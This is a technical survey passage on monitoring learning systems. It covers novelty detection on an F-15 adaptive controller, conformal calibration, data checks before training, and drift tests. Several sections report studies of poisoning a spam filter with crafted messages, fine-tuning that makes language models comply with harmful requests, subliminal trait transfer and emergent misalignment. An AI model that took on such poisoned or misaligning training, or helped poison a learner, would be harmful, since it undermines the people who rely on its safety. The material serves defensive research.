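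*The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description* (2018) offers another such rule. Its kernel divides by 2s² where the F-15 formula divides by s², so copying a width from one paper into software that uses the other's formula produces a different detector. In the example above, a width of 1 would give a squared radius of 0.197 with this kernel, not 0.316.

A single width also applies the same scale to every measurement. A change of 100 feet in altitude adds 10,000 to the squared distance, while a change of 0.1 in Mach number adds only 0.01. Without rescaling, the detector would respond almost only to altitude.

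The strict sphere must contain every nominal point, so one bad reading can inflate it. *Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004) presents a version that tolerates outliers in the training set. It minimises R² + C Σ ξᵢ, where ξᵢ is the amount by which point i's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², and C sets the penalty for that excess. Every point outside the sphere has a multiplier equal to C, and the multipliers sum to 1, so at most 1/C points can lie outside. For 800 points, C = 0.025 allows up to 40 exclusions, or 5 percent.

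Chang and colleagues show that the useful range of C is narrower than users had assumed. Raising C above 1 has no effect. Below 1/N (0.00125 for 800 points), the best sphere has radius zero, and the detector rejects every input that does not coincide with the centre. Users of their software had problems in this range. Between these limits, if every multiplier is either 0 or C, a whole interval of radii is equally good, and their software takes the middle of the interval.

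The number of support points gives a rough ceiling on false alarms. If engineers remove a point whose multiplier is zero and refit the sphere, the sphere does not change and still accepts that point. Only support points can fall outside the sphere when they are left out. If 40 of 800 points are support points, holding out each point in turn would therefore produce at most 40 rejections, or 5 percent. The chance of rejecting a new nominal input from the same source is also limited to about 5 percent. At 20 inputs a second, that still allows up to about one false alarm per second on average.

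### What the detector did on the F-15 simulator

Liu and colleagues tested SVDD with a high-fidelity simulator of the F-15's learning controller. They recorded 40 seconds of nominal flight at 20 frames a second and fitted the boundary to the resulting 800 points. Each point had seven numbers: three of the discrepancies that the learner trains on, and sensor readings including Mach number, angle of attack and altitude. The data were for one of the learner's five sub-networks.

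Liu and colleagues then simulated two failures, each in a run of about 10 seconds, or 200 frames. In one run, the left stabilator locked at +3 degrees at frame 100. In the other, the right aileron lost half its surface at the same frame. The novelty scores peaked after frame 100 in both runs and were higher for the aileron failure, which they regard as the more substantial damage. Many points from the aileron run fell outside the boundary.

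This evidence is encouraging but limited. The paper shows plots for one run of each of two simulated failures and calls the detection "reasonably effective and accurate", but gives no false-alarm rate or miss rate. The runs contain only 200 frames from before the failures, which is too few to establish a useful false-alarm rate. Even if none of those frames had raised an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be 1.5 percent, or about one false alarm every three seconds at 20 frames a second. Successive frames also resemble each other, so these 200 carry less information than 200 independent ones.

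A second reason for caution is that three of the seven numbers are discrepancies, which grow after damage by design. A plain limit on each discrepancy might have raised the same alarms, but Liu and colleagues report no comparison with this simpler method.

Later accounts of the work make stronger claims. According to the abstract of *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, the tool "effectively filters out transients and detects failures", and the paper discusses the method's accuracy. In the doctoral dissertation *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) concludes that the tool detects failures accurately and in real time. Neither abstract gives a rate for these claims.

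### The cost of fitting the boundary

SVDD compares every nominal point with every other, and according to Liu, the standard computation grows as n^3 for n points. Liu's "decompose and combine" strategy reduces this to n^(3/2) log n (the abstract prints the exponent as "32", evidently 3/2 with the fraction bar missing). Doubling the nominal data multiplies the work by eight with the standard method and by about three with Liu's.

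The speedup applies to fitting the boundary. Judging an input already took little computation, because it needs only one kernel value per support point. Fast fitting matters if engineers want to refit the boundary in service, for instance after accepting a new flight condition as nominal.

*Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* (2026) addresses the same problem two decades later in the one-class support vector machine, a close relative of SVDD that produces the same boundary when used with a Gaussian kernel. The paper ranks it among the most competitive one-class methods but finds that it still scales badly to large datasets. The proposed remedy divides the data further than Liu's does, fitting a separate model to each data point and then combining the models into one.

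### Distances in many dimensions

An F-15 frame has seven numbers, while a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Most research on novelty in inputs this large concerns frozen networks, as do the results below unless otherwise noted.

The Mahalanobis distance extends the number of standard deviations from the mean to several measurements, accounting for how they vary together. For nominal data with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). Suppose two airspeed sensors normally agree, with a correlation of 0.9, and each reading is in standard deviations from its mean. If both sensors read +2, the squared distance is 4.2. If one reads +2 and the other −2, it is 80, although neither reading is unusual on its own. The measure assumes that nominal data form one roughly elliptical cloud. If they form two, the mean may fall in the empty space between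 them, and the detector would rate inputs there as the most normal. The measure also needs more examples than dimensions, because otherwise Σ has no inverse.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the nominal data. The detector stores that data and scores an input by its distance to the closest stored point, or to the k-th closest. This works even when the data form separate clusters, but the stored points must cover every nominal condition densely, and one faulty recording among them makes the detector accept similar faults.

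Both distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. If each point consists of independent, normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1, two random points with 7 values each are about 3.6 apart, give or take 1. With 10,000 values each, they are about 141 apart, still give or take 1, so nearly all points are about equally far from each other. The effect is weaker in real images because neighbouring pixels are related, but raw-pixel distances still make poor scores because shifting a picture slightly can change most of its pixels without changing what it shows.

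One solution, deep SVDD, is to have a neural network learn a smaller representation and fit the sphere there. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* uses it among other methods. Engineers fix a centre and train the network to map nominal examples close to it. An input's distance from the centre is its score. Training can fail if the network maps every input to the centre, because the sphere then has radius zero and detects nothing. To prevent this, engineers leave out the network's bias terms (constants added at each layer), which would let it produce the centre whatever the input, and avoid activation functions with bounded output.

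Koutsoukos reports one test on airport images from Boeing. The training and calibration images showed aeroplanes and ground vehicles, and people were the unknown class. The detector, which combined deep SVDD with a second network, reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.85 on 3,249 test images of known classes and 1,135 of the unknown class. This means that, given one random image of each kind, it rates the unknown one as more unusual about 85 percent of the time. That is well above chance, but weak for a monitor that has to judge many images a second.

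### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds an approximate copy. Engineers train it on nominal data and use the difference between the input and the copy as the novelty score. Hanson, Kuhn and Santoso describe an early use at Siemens, where a network learned to rebuild vibration or current-type spectra from healthy electric motors.

The method assumes that the network reconstructs familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, and either assumption can fail. A network with enough capacity may learn to copy almost anything, particularly a plain image with little detail. Koutsoukos notes that variational autoencoders, which compress each input to a range of possible codes instead of a single one, have difficulty reproducing fine detail even in familiar images. Much of that detail has no effect on the network that the monitor protects, so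 Koutsoukos multiplies the error by a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that influence the protected network's output. This reduces irrelevant error, but if the protected network wrongly ignores a pedestrian, the saliency map may also give the pedestrian little weight, and the monitor may miss the problem.

### Density models and foreign images

A density model estimates how likely an input is under the distribution of the training data. A detector can use this estimate to flag unlikely inputs. This seems like the most principled approach, and researchers widely expected it to work.

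*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that flagging inputs to which a generative model assigns low likelihood can fail badly. Models trained on photographs of common objects such as dogs, trucks and horses assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they had trained on. The same failure appeared in three families of model and with several other pairs of datasets, including celebrity faces for training and house numbers for testing. A monitor that flagged low likelihood would have passed the unfamiliar images more readily than the familiar ones.

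Researchers have offered two compatible explanations. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) finds that simple images get the highest likelihoods and complex ones tend to get the lowest, whatever they depict. Images of house numbers, which are simpler than images of dogs, got higher likelihoods than the training data, while traffic signs got lower ones, as unfamiliar images should. The paper reports that correcting the likelihood for an estimate of the image's complexity produced a detector that matched or beat the best methods of the time.

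Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that the most likely points may lie far from where the data fall. In the earlier example of 10,000 independent, normally distributed values, the most likely combination is all zeros, yet an input of all zeros would be very strange, because real samples lie about 100 units from it and practically never come closer than 95. Their test compares an input's likelihood with the likelihoods the model gives to nominal data, so it can flag values that are too high as well as too low. The test caught the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but not all. Since it reduces each image to one number, a foreign image with an ordinary likelihood can still get through.

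### Scores taken from the network itself

A classifier already produces a rough confidence score, the probability it assigns to its top class. The score takes no extra work to obtain, but the probabilities must sum to 1 over the known classes, and a network can assign a probability near 1 to one class for an image that belongs to none of them.

Engineers can instead train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs disagree. If five networks estimate the distance to the car ahead at 39 to 42 metres, the scene is probably familiar, whereas estimates of 12, 24, 31, 55 and 70 metres probably mean it is unfamiliar. *incDFM*, a 2022 paper on detecting novelty while a network keeps learning, says such ensembles produce high-quality uncertainty estimates. The method relies on the networks making different mistakes, but networks that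 share training data and design may all make the same mistake with high confidence. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computation to run as a single network.

A third option is to apply a Mahalanobis distance, a nearest-neighbour search or SVDD to the network's activations (the values that its inner layers compute), which describe an image in far fewer numbers than its pixels do. This works only if the activations retain the information that makes an input unusual. A network trained to tell aeroplanes from trucks, for example, may not keep the features that distinguish a person from both.

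Another weakness of activations is that they change with every update to adaptive software. A boundary fitted before an update describes the old network, so the detector may flag familiar inputs or accept strange ones even when the outside world has not changed. Engineers can refit the boundary after each update or compute the score with a separate, frozen network. The frozen network gives stable scores, but it keeps flagging conditions that the learner has since learned to handle until someone adds them to the nominal data.

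*incDFM* addresses that last step. Research on continual learning often assumes an oracle that identifies new inputs for the network. The paper proposes replacing the oracle with a novelty detector that grows as the network learns, and reports state-of-the-art detection on several image collections adapted for continual learning. These staged tasks with curated images are very different from the operation of a flight controller that updates many times a second.

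### From a score to a p-value

A score of 1.298 has no meaning outside its own detector. Conformal calibration converts it into a p-value: the probability that a nominal input would score at least as high. Koutsoukos applies it to both autoencoders and deep SVDD, in this order:

1. Split the nominal data into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Fit the detector to the training part only.
3. Score every example in the calibration part.
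4. For each new input, find the share of calibration scores that are at least as high as its own.

The exact version counts the new input among the examples. If k of m calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, then p = (k + 1) / (m + 1). For example, if two of 99 calibration scores are at least as high, p = 3/100 = 0.03. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less, it will flag at most 5 percent of nominal inputs.

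The proof assumes that the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 percent chance of being among the top five. This holds regardless of the shape of the data or the quality of the score. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy the same limit and detect nothing, so the guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit misses.

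Low false-alarm rates also require a lot of data, because p can never fall below 1/(m + 1). If engineers set aside 200 of the F-15's 800 points for calibration, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201. At 20 frames a second, an alarm with that threshold could still go off about once every ten seconds in normal flight. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a threshold of 1/72,000 and at least 71,999 calibration frames, which is an hour of normal flight.

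Those frames would also have to be exchangeable with the ones in service, but consecutive frames are not exchangeable. Koutsoukos acknowledges that inputs to a vehicle arrive one by one and depend on each other in time. In the slides' emergency-braking simulation, the camera takes 20 pictures a second, so one odd but harmless scene produces a run of small p-values. Tests that combine p-values over time then move towards an alarm even when every input is familiar. For deep SVDD, Koutsoukos addresses this by assuming exchangeability only within a short window, which requires pictures to arrive much faster than the situation changes.

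For the autoencoder, Koutsoukos generates several variants of each input, computes a p-value for each variant, and treats the p-values as independent. That assumption seems too strong, because all the variants come from one picture. If the picture is rare but nominal, the variants will tend to have small p-values together, and ten small p-values will provide little more evidence of novelty than one.

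The 5 percent false-alarm limit also applies only to the average over all nominal conditions. If turbulence makes up 2 percent of the calibration data, the detector could flag every turbulent frame and stay within the limit, even though the pilot would get false alarms throughout the turbulence. Engineers can calibrate separately for turbulence if they have enough turbulent data.

Training the learner can also invalidate the calibration. If the novelty score uses the learner's activations, the calibration examples must be scored again after every update, because their old scores came from a different network. Those examples must also stay out of the training data. If the learner trains on them, they will usually score as more familiar than fresh nominal inputs, so the fresh inputs will get p-values that are too small, and false alarms will exceed the stated limit.

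## Checking data before the system learns from it

A bad input can cause one bad output, but if the learner trains on that input, the error enters its parameters and affects later outputs too. For example, a learner might keep a single number, its estimate of how strongly an aircraft responds to its tail, and move that number a tenth of the way towards each new reading. If the estimate starts at the true value of 1 and a glitch produces a reading of 10, the estimate jumps to 1.9. It is still 1.31 after ten good readings, and the error takes 22 good readings to fall below a tenth of its original size.

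That learner recovers because good readings keep arriving. The F-15's online network stores its corrections by flight condition, so an error learned at one speed and altitude may stay there until the aircraft returns to them. A learner can also cut off the data that would correct it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) points out that the typical user rarely looks in the spam folder. If a filter wrongly learns to mark invoices as spam, few people will see the mistake and report it.

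Engineers therefore check data before training, usually starting with the cheapest checks so that the expensive ones have less to process.

### Rules, origins and labels

The check that takes the least effort is data validation, in which a program compares each record with written rules, for example, that altitude must be present, numeric and within a plausible range. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper from Google, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argue that errors in the input data can cancel any gain from a faster or more accurate algorithm, and that teams should treat data as a production asset as important as the algorithm.

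A range check rejects an altitude of 900,000 feet but accepts 3,000 metres recorded as 3,000 feet. Missing values need their own rule, because many systems replace them with a stand-in number, and 0 looks like a real angle. A sensor stuck at one plausible value also passes every range check, so it helps to require readings to vary during a manoeuvre.

These rules raise false alarms too. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) report a method that averaged 2.1 times the precision of an earlier one in a case study at a large technology company. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real problem, so if one alarm in five were real with the earlier method, about two in five would be real with the new one.

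The next check covers origin and duplicates. Each record should include which sensor, person or program produced it, and when. A record that appears 50 times has about 50 times as much influence on the learner as a record that appears once. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the held-out data (examples kept back for testing), the learner can get the test item right from memory.

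The next step is to check the labels, which are the outputs supplied as correct for each example. If two nearly identical inputs have different labels, one label may be wrong, or both may be right if concept drift occurred between them. Dates help distinguish these cases. Conflicts scattered over the whole period suggest careless labelling, while conflicts between records from before and after a particular moment suggest that something broke or changed then.

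### Loss and gradient

Engineers can also use the learner itself to check data. The loss on an example measures how far the learner's output is from the label. An unusually high loss may mean the label is wrong, but valid examples can also have a high loss, just as they can have a high novelty score. Engineers should therefore review the example before discarding it.

The gradient contains more information, because it gives the direction in which training on an example would push each parameter. Suppose a learner has two parameters, and the gradient of its loss on held-out data is (2, 1). Its dot product with the gradient of a training example, (3, −1), is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. With a step size of 0.01, one step on that example lowers the held-out loss by about 0.05. An example with gradient (−3, 1) raises it by about the same amount. Both training gradients have the same length, so a filter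 based only on gradient length would treat the helpful and harmful examples alike.

### Trial training

The most direct check is to train on the candidate data and see what happens. Nelson and colleagues call their version "reject on negative impact" and tested it on a spam filter:

1. Draw 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
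3. Count how many of the 50 validation messages each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with five independent draws, average the difference, and reject the candidate if it does significant harm.

A test of this method used 120 ordinary spam messages and seven kinds of message designed to damage the filter broadly. Each damaging message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter sorted correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those figures separated the two groups perfectly.

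The method works partly because a single message has a large effect in a training set of 21. In a set of 10,000, its effect would be almost undetectable. The small set also exaggerates the effect of harmless messages. Training on ordinary spam made the filter misclassify up to 4.4 more of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in the validation sample. Nelson and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary. They saw no false alarms in 120 messages, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5 percent.

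The check failed on messages aimed at blocking one particular future email. Nothing in the validation sample resembled that email, so the check did not detect the harm. It can miss accidental damage in the same way, because a validation sample reveals damage only to the kinds of cases it contains.

Trial training can also reject good data. If all the held-out data were collected before an aircraft was damaged, training on correct data from after the damage will make the learner less accurate on the held-out data. Engineers have to add held-out cases from the changed conditions, or judge the trial by functional invariants instead of accuracy on old data.

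### Why one example's effect is hard to see

Suppose a learner gets 95 percent of 1,000 held-out items right. The standard error, the typical amount by which this figure would vary from one sample of items to another, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points.

A single training example that lowers accuracy by 0.1 points changes the result on one of the 1,000 held-out items. Engineers would need about 190,000 held-out items for a 0.1-point drop to equal two standard errors.

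A paired comparison is more sensitive than testing the two versions of the learner on separate samples. Both versions answer the same 1,000 items, and engineers look only at the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that after training on a candidate batch, the learner gets 14 items wrong that it previously got right, and 4 right that it previously got wrong, so accuracy falls from 95 to 94 percent. With two separate samples of 1,000 items, a one-point fall would be about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. In the paired comparison, the standard error is only about 0.4 points. If losses and gains were equally likely, 14 or more of the 18 changes would be losses only about 1.5 percent of the time.

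Even a paired test cannot detect the effect of a single harmful example, because one break and no repairs could just be chance. But 20 such examples, tested as a batch, would lower accuracy by about 2 points if their effects added up, and a paired test could easily detect that. Engineers can then look for the cause by splitting the batch in half and testing each half. This search stops working once the pieces are too small for their effects to be distinguished from random variation.

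Training itself also causes variation. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often language models named particular animals, and found that some rates rose, some fell, and some spiked briefly even when the training data had no intended preference. The rates moved most for animals that a model already named often, with a correlation of 0.87 in one setting and 0.83 in another. A trial should therefore compare the candidate run with a control run that trains on the same number of ordinary examples with the same settings, rather than with the untrained model.

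Small losses in performance can also add up across batches even when each batch passes the check, so engineers should compare the learner with a fixed older version as well as with the latest one.

### Harmless-looking items that do harm together

Most of the recent evidence on this problem comes from language models that do not learn while in use. Researchers fine-tune a trained model (train it further on a smaller dataset), then test it with no further training. A company that retrains a model in batches repeats the fine-tuning step many times.

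In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary collections of questions and answers that are not meant to teach harmful behaviour. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 11 percent of the requests in one safety test. It did so for 62 percent after training on 10,000 items from the Alpaca collection, and for more than 80 percent after training on 10,000 from Dolly.

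The models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but had become more likely to comply with both. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the cumulative effect of the training examples. Each helpful answer slightly strengthens the tendency to answer, and thousands of them can weaken the tendency to refuse. No item need be bad on its own, so a search for a single bad item can miss the problem.

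A content filter is of limited use for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 only on the 1,000 Dolly items that a safety classifier rated riskiest, and the harmful-answer rate was 41 percent, compared with about 22 percent for 1,000 random items. The classifier had therefore identified some of the harmful data, but the 1,000 items that their own method ranked riskiest produced a rate of 85 percent.

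### Scoring data by an activation direction

Their method looks at the model's activations instead of the text alone. Researchers can average a model's activations over answers that show some trait, average them over answers that do not, and subtract. The result is a direction v that roughly represents the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced such directions for character traits in 2025 under the name persona vectors, and used them to score training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula:

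score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the answer the model would give on its own, and a(…) is the activations for a prompt and answer together. The formula subtracts the value for the model's own answer because training changes little where the model already behaves as the data would teach it to. If the training answer measures 3.0 along the direction and the model's own answer measures 2.9, the score is only 0.1. If they measure 1.5 and 0.2, the score is 1.3, and the training answer is likely to change the model more.

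Zhang and colleagues use a score of this form with a direction for compliance. After they removed the 20 percent of Alpaca items with the highest scores, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 32.5 percent of requests. The rate was 39.5 percent with the best rival filter, and 52 and 58 percent with two filters based on gradients. Removing a fifth of the data prevented more than half of the increase in harmful answers from fine-tuning, but the model was still about three times as likely to give one as before fine-tuning. With Dolly, the rate after filtering was higher, at 47 percent. The results for another model, Qwen2.5, include two rows identical to rows for Llama 3, probably because of a copying error, so those comparisons are less reliable.

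Kowal and colleagues tested persona-vector scores independently of the people who proposed them. They built four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves were bad medical advice, offensive opinions, insecure code and wrong mathematics. They scored every item, removed the highest or the lowest scorers, retrained the model on the rest, and had a language model rate how "evil" the retrained model was. When the flawed data resembled the trait, as with opinions and medical advice, the scores worked about as well as methods that need much more computation, or better. With wrong mathematics the scores became unreliable, and a simpler version without the subtraction sometimes failed entirely.

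A derivation in the same paper suggests why. It obtains the projection score from a fuller estimate of an example's influence by leaving out the terms that describe how a change learned on one input carries over to another. This probably does little harm when the training data resemble the test questions, but arithmetic mistakes differ from malicious answers.

The scores are attractive mainly because they are quick to compute. For 1,000 examples, the version with the subtraction took 142 seconds and the simpler one took 57. Influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how much the model would change if one example counted more or less, took 1,161 seconds, even without a computationally intensive preparatory calculation.

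Kowal and colleagues also tested the filters on a real collection of human-written conversations. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent that the simpler version ranked safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but an "evil" score of 0.8. Filtering did not reduce measured ability, though the harm it prevented was small to begin with.

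No score computed only from the data and the starting model can be right in every case, because the outcome also depends on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a result by Drake and Eberstadt for a large model trained on insecure code. The model moved towards a misaligned persona when trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, but not with full fine-tuning on the same data. Such a score would have been the same for both runs.

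### Forecasting the effect of a whole dataset

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict how training on a whole dataset would change a model's behavior, without doing the training. They average the model's activations over the dataset and add a multiple of that average to its activations while it answers test questions. The changed answers are the forecast. On one model this took 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

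The datasets contained nothing that visibly concerned their target, but were meant to make the model name it as a favourite. The figures are the percentage of answers that did so:

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

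The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but would have led an engineer to expect a modest shift, when the model came to give one answer almost every time. The fourth looks wrong because it missed the collapse caused by fine-tuning itself. In a control run, fine-tuning on ordinary data cut the rate for New York to 0.8 percent, and the biased data raised the rate slightly compared with that run.

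Wang and colleagues also chose the best result from a range of multiples, but an engineer who has not yet trained the model would not know which multiple to trust. Every item in each of their datasets carried the bias, whereas a real batch would probably mix biased items with ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues leave that harder case to later work.

Keyword filters and language-model filters found nothing in any of the four datasets, partly because the researchers had already screened the data with both methods. The result still shows that a dataset can pass such screening and change a model drastically.

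### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up, in which researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data contained neither the instruction nor any words about animals.

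Nief and colleagues find that the effect depends heavily on conditions, including the rank of the LoRA addition, which sets how many numbers training can adjust. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 65,000. The student named wolves as its preference 8.9 percent of the time before training, 50 percent after training at rank 32, but only 22 percent at rank 256. The effect did not appear with full fine-tuning, or in Llama 3.1.

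The other condition is the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes each conversation. The 50 percent rate applies when the student has the same system prompt in testing as in training. With an empty prompt, the rate was 13 percent. An acceptance test under the wrong prompt could therefore pass a student that has picked up the trait. Engineers should test with every system prompt the model had in training and every one it will have in service.

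Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA settings and context. Their experiments support this conclusion for two small open models. Cloud and colleagues, however, found the effect reliably in the commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It is less clear whether the conclusion applies to those models, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

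Even if the effect is rare, content filters can fail to stop it. In the experiment, the trait passed to the student despite a filter strict enough to leave only numbers. Nief and colleagues mention a remedy from earlier work, which excludes from training the positions where teacher and student would predict different tokens (the pieces of text that a model handles), but this requires access to the teacher. A simpler measure is to record where the data came from. The record cannot show that a trait has passed, but if the teacher later turns out to have a bad one, the maker can find everything that teacher wrote. For text written by a model, the record should therefore include the model's version and the instructions it was following.

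### Quarantine, records and undoing a bad batch

Some problems become visible only after a batch has passed every check. A sensor fault may not be found until the next inspection, and the correct label for a medical image may arrive weeks later. Quarantine stores new data where the learner cannot yet train on them, which gives such evidence time to arrive. A filter that retrains weekly can easily hold each message for several days. A flight controller can perhaps wait a few seconds, which is long enough to catch a glitch but not slow sensor drift.

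For data that leave quarantine, engineers need to be able to reconstruct what the learner did with them. A usable record contains:

- the raw data of each batch, with their origin and the results of every check
- the version of the learner before and after training on the batch
- the settings, the order of the examples and the random seed
- the version of the learner that was in service when each item was collected

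How hard it is to undo a bad batch depends on the learner. The spam filter that Nelson and colleagues studied scores each word by counting the spam and legitimate messages that contain it. If a message was mislabelled, the software can subtract it from the counts, which leaves the filter exactly what it would have been without that message. Engineers normally can't subtract a bad update from a neural network, because every later update started from parameters that the bad one had changed. They have to restore the last version before the batch and retrain on everything that came later. If a company updates its model every five hours and finds a bad batch after three days, it has to repeat about 14 updates.

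The fourth item in the list matters for those repeated updates. After a bad batch, the learner's behaviour affects the data it collects, so later batches may contain the bad batch's influence indirectly. If a coding assistant learned a bad habit on Monday, Tuesday's data includes users' reactions to that habit. Removing Monday's batch leaves those reactions in place. Engineers can find them and decide whether to keep them only if they have a record of which version produced each item.

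A learner that updates many times a second cannot save every version, but it can save one every minute. If a sensor failed at 14:02 and the monitor detected it at 14:07, the system can return to the version saved at 14:01. It loses whatever it had correctly learned about the aircraft in those six minutes, unless it can replay the good data without the failed sensor. The aircraft needs the fallback until the system catches up.

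## Detecting drift in the data stream

A data stream can drift even when every item passes the checks on single inputs and training batches. Suppose a novelty detector flags any reading more than 3 standard deviations from the nominal mean, and the mean then shifts by half a standard deviation. Among 100 normally distributed readings, the expected number of alarms rises from 0.3 to 0.6, too small a change to notice easily. But the average of 100 readings normally varies by only about 0.1 standard deviations, so the shift is five times the usual variation. To build a monitor that compares groups of items, engineers have to decide what to measure, which reference data to use, how many items to compare and which test to apply.

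### What to measure, and how much of it

| Measured quantity | Needs correct labels | Drift it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No | A change in the right answer for the same input |
| The model's outputs | No | The same, and input changes that leave the outputs alike |
| The model's errors | Yes | Changes that leave the average error alone, and recent changes whose labels have not arrived |

Images and long records contain too many numbers to compare directly, so engineers first reduce each item to a short list of numbers, such as a network's activations or the probabilities a classifier gives to its classes. This reduction may discard the feature that is drifting.

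Drift monitors often track inputs and outputs because labels are expensive. But *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) argues that input drift is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. A model may handle the new mix of inputs as well as the old one, and concept drift can lower its accuracy without changing the inputs.

The number of items in each comparison limits how small a shift the monitor can find. If two samples of n items come from the same source, the difference between their means has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations, so finding a shift half as large takes four times as many items. The standard error is 0.063 for samples of 500 and 0.022 for samples of 4,000. Larger samples can reveal smaller shifts, but they take longer to collect, and a small sample can reveal a large shift sooner. A clinic that takes 100 X-rays a day needs 40 days to collect 4,000,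 and a change that began on day 35 would affect only a small part of the sample.

### How the common tests work

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares how a single variable, such as age, is distributed in two samples. For each possible value, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest difference between those shares. If 40 percent of the reference patients but 65 percent of recent ones are 60 or younger, the statistic is at least 0.25. With 75 items in each sample, the statistic exceeds about 0.22 by chance in 5 percent of comparisons, so 0.25 would raise an alarm at that threshold. With 4,000 in each, the threshold falls to 0.03. Ginart and colleagues used this test on models' confidence scores, comparing the latest 75 scores with the previous 75.

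Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares items described by many numbers at once. It relies on a kernel, the kind of similarity measure that also bends the boundary in SVDD:

MMD² = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If the three averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. To find out whether 0.12 is large, the software pools the two samples, splits the pool at random 1,000 times and repeats the calculation for each split. If 10 of the splits give 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

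A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart handles items one at a time and adds up small deviations in the same direction:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds zₜ − k to a running total S for each new item and resets S to 0 if it becomes negative. Here zₜ is the new value in standard deviations from its normal mean, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. With k = 0.5, the values 1.2, 0.9 and 1.6 raise S from 0 to 0.7, then 1.1, then 2.2, though none of them is unusual alone. If the mean has shifted by 1, S grows by 0.5 per item on average and reaches h = 5 after about 10 items. Without a shift, independent normal values produce a false alarm about once in 930 items. A flight controller handling 20 items a second would get a false alarm about every 47 seconds.

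Those figures depend on knowing the distribution. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) argues that CUSUM and the related Shiryaev–Roberts statistic rely on very strong assumptions about the data before and after the change, and that engineers usually do not know what kind of change to expect.

With an adaptive window, engineers don't have to choose the length in advance. The software keeps a growing window of recent values and repeatedly checks every split into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. For example, if the window holds 400 predictions, with 5 percent errors in the oldest 300 and 25 percent in the latest 100, the difference is 4.4 standard errors. That is convincing even after testing 399 splits, so the software keeps only the latest 100. When the average is stable,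 the window grows again, which lets the software detect smaller changes.

CUSUM charts and adaptive windows can also run on inputs or outputs. They need labels only when the number they follow is an error.

### The cost of testing every day

A test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm in 5 percent of comparisons when nothing has changed. If engineers run it daily, they should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 14 days is 51 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

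Daily tests on a rolling window are far from independent, because two consecutive 14-day windows share 13 days of data. False alarms still average 18 a year, but they come in runs, which engineers could easily mistake for confirmation of drift.

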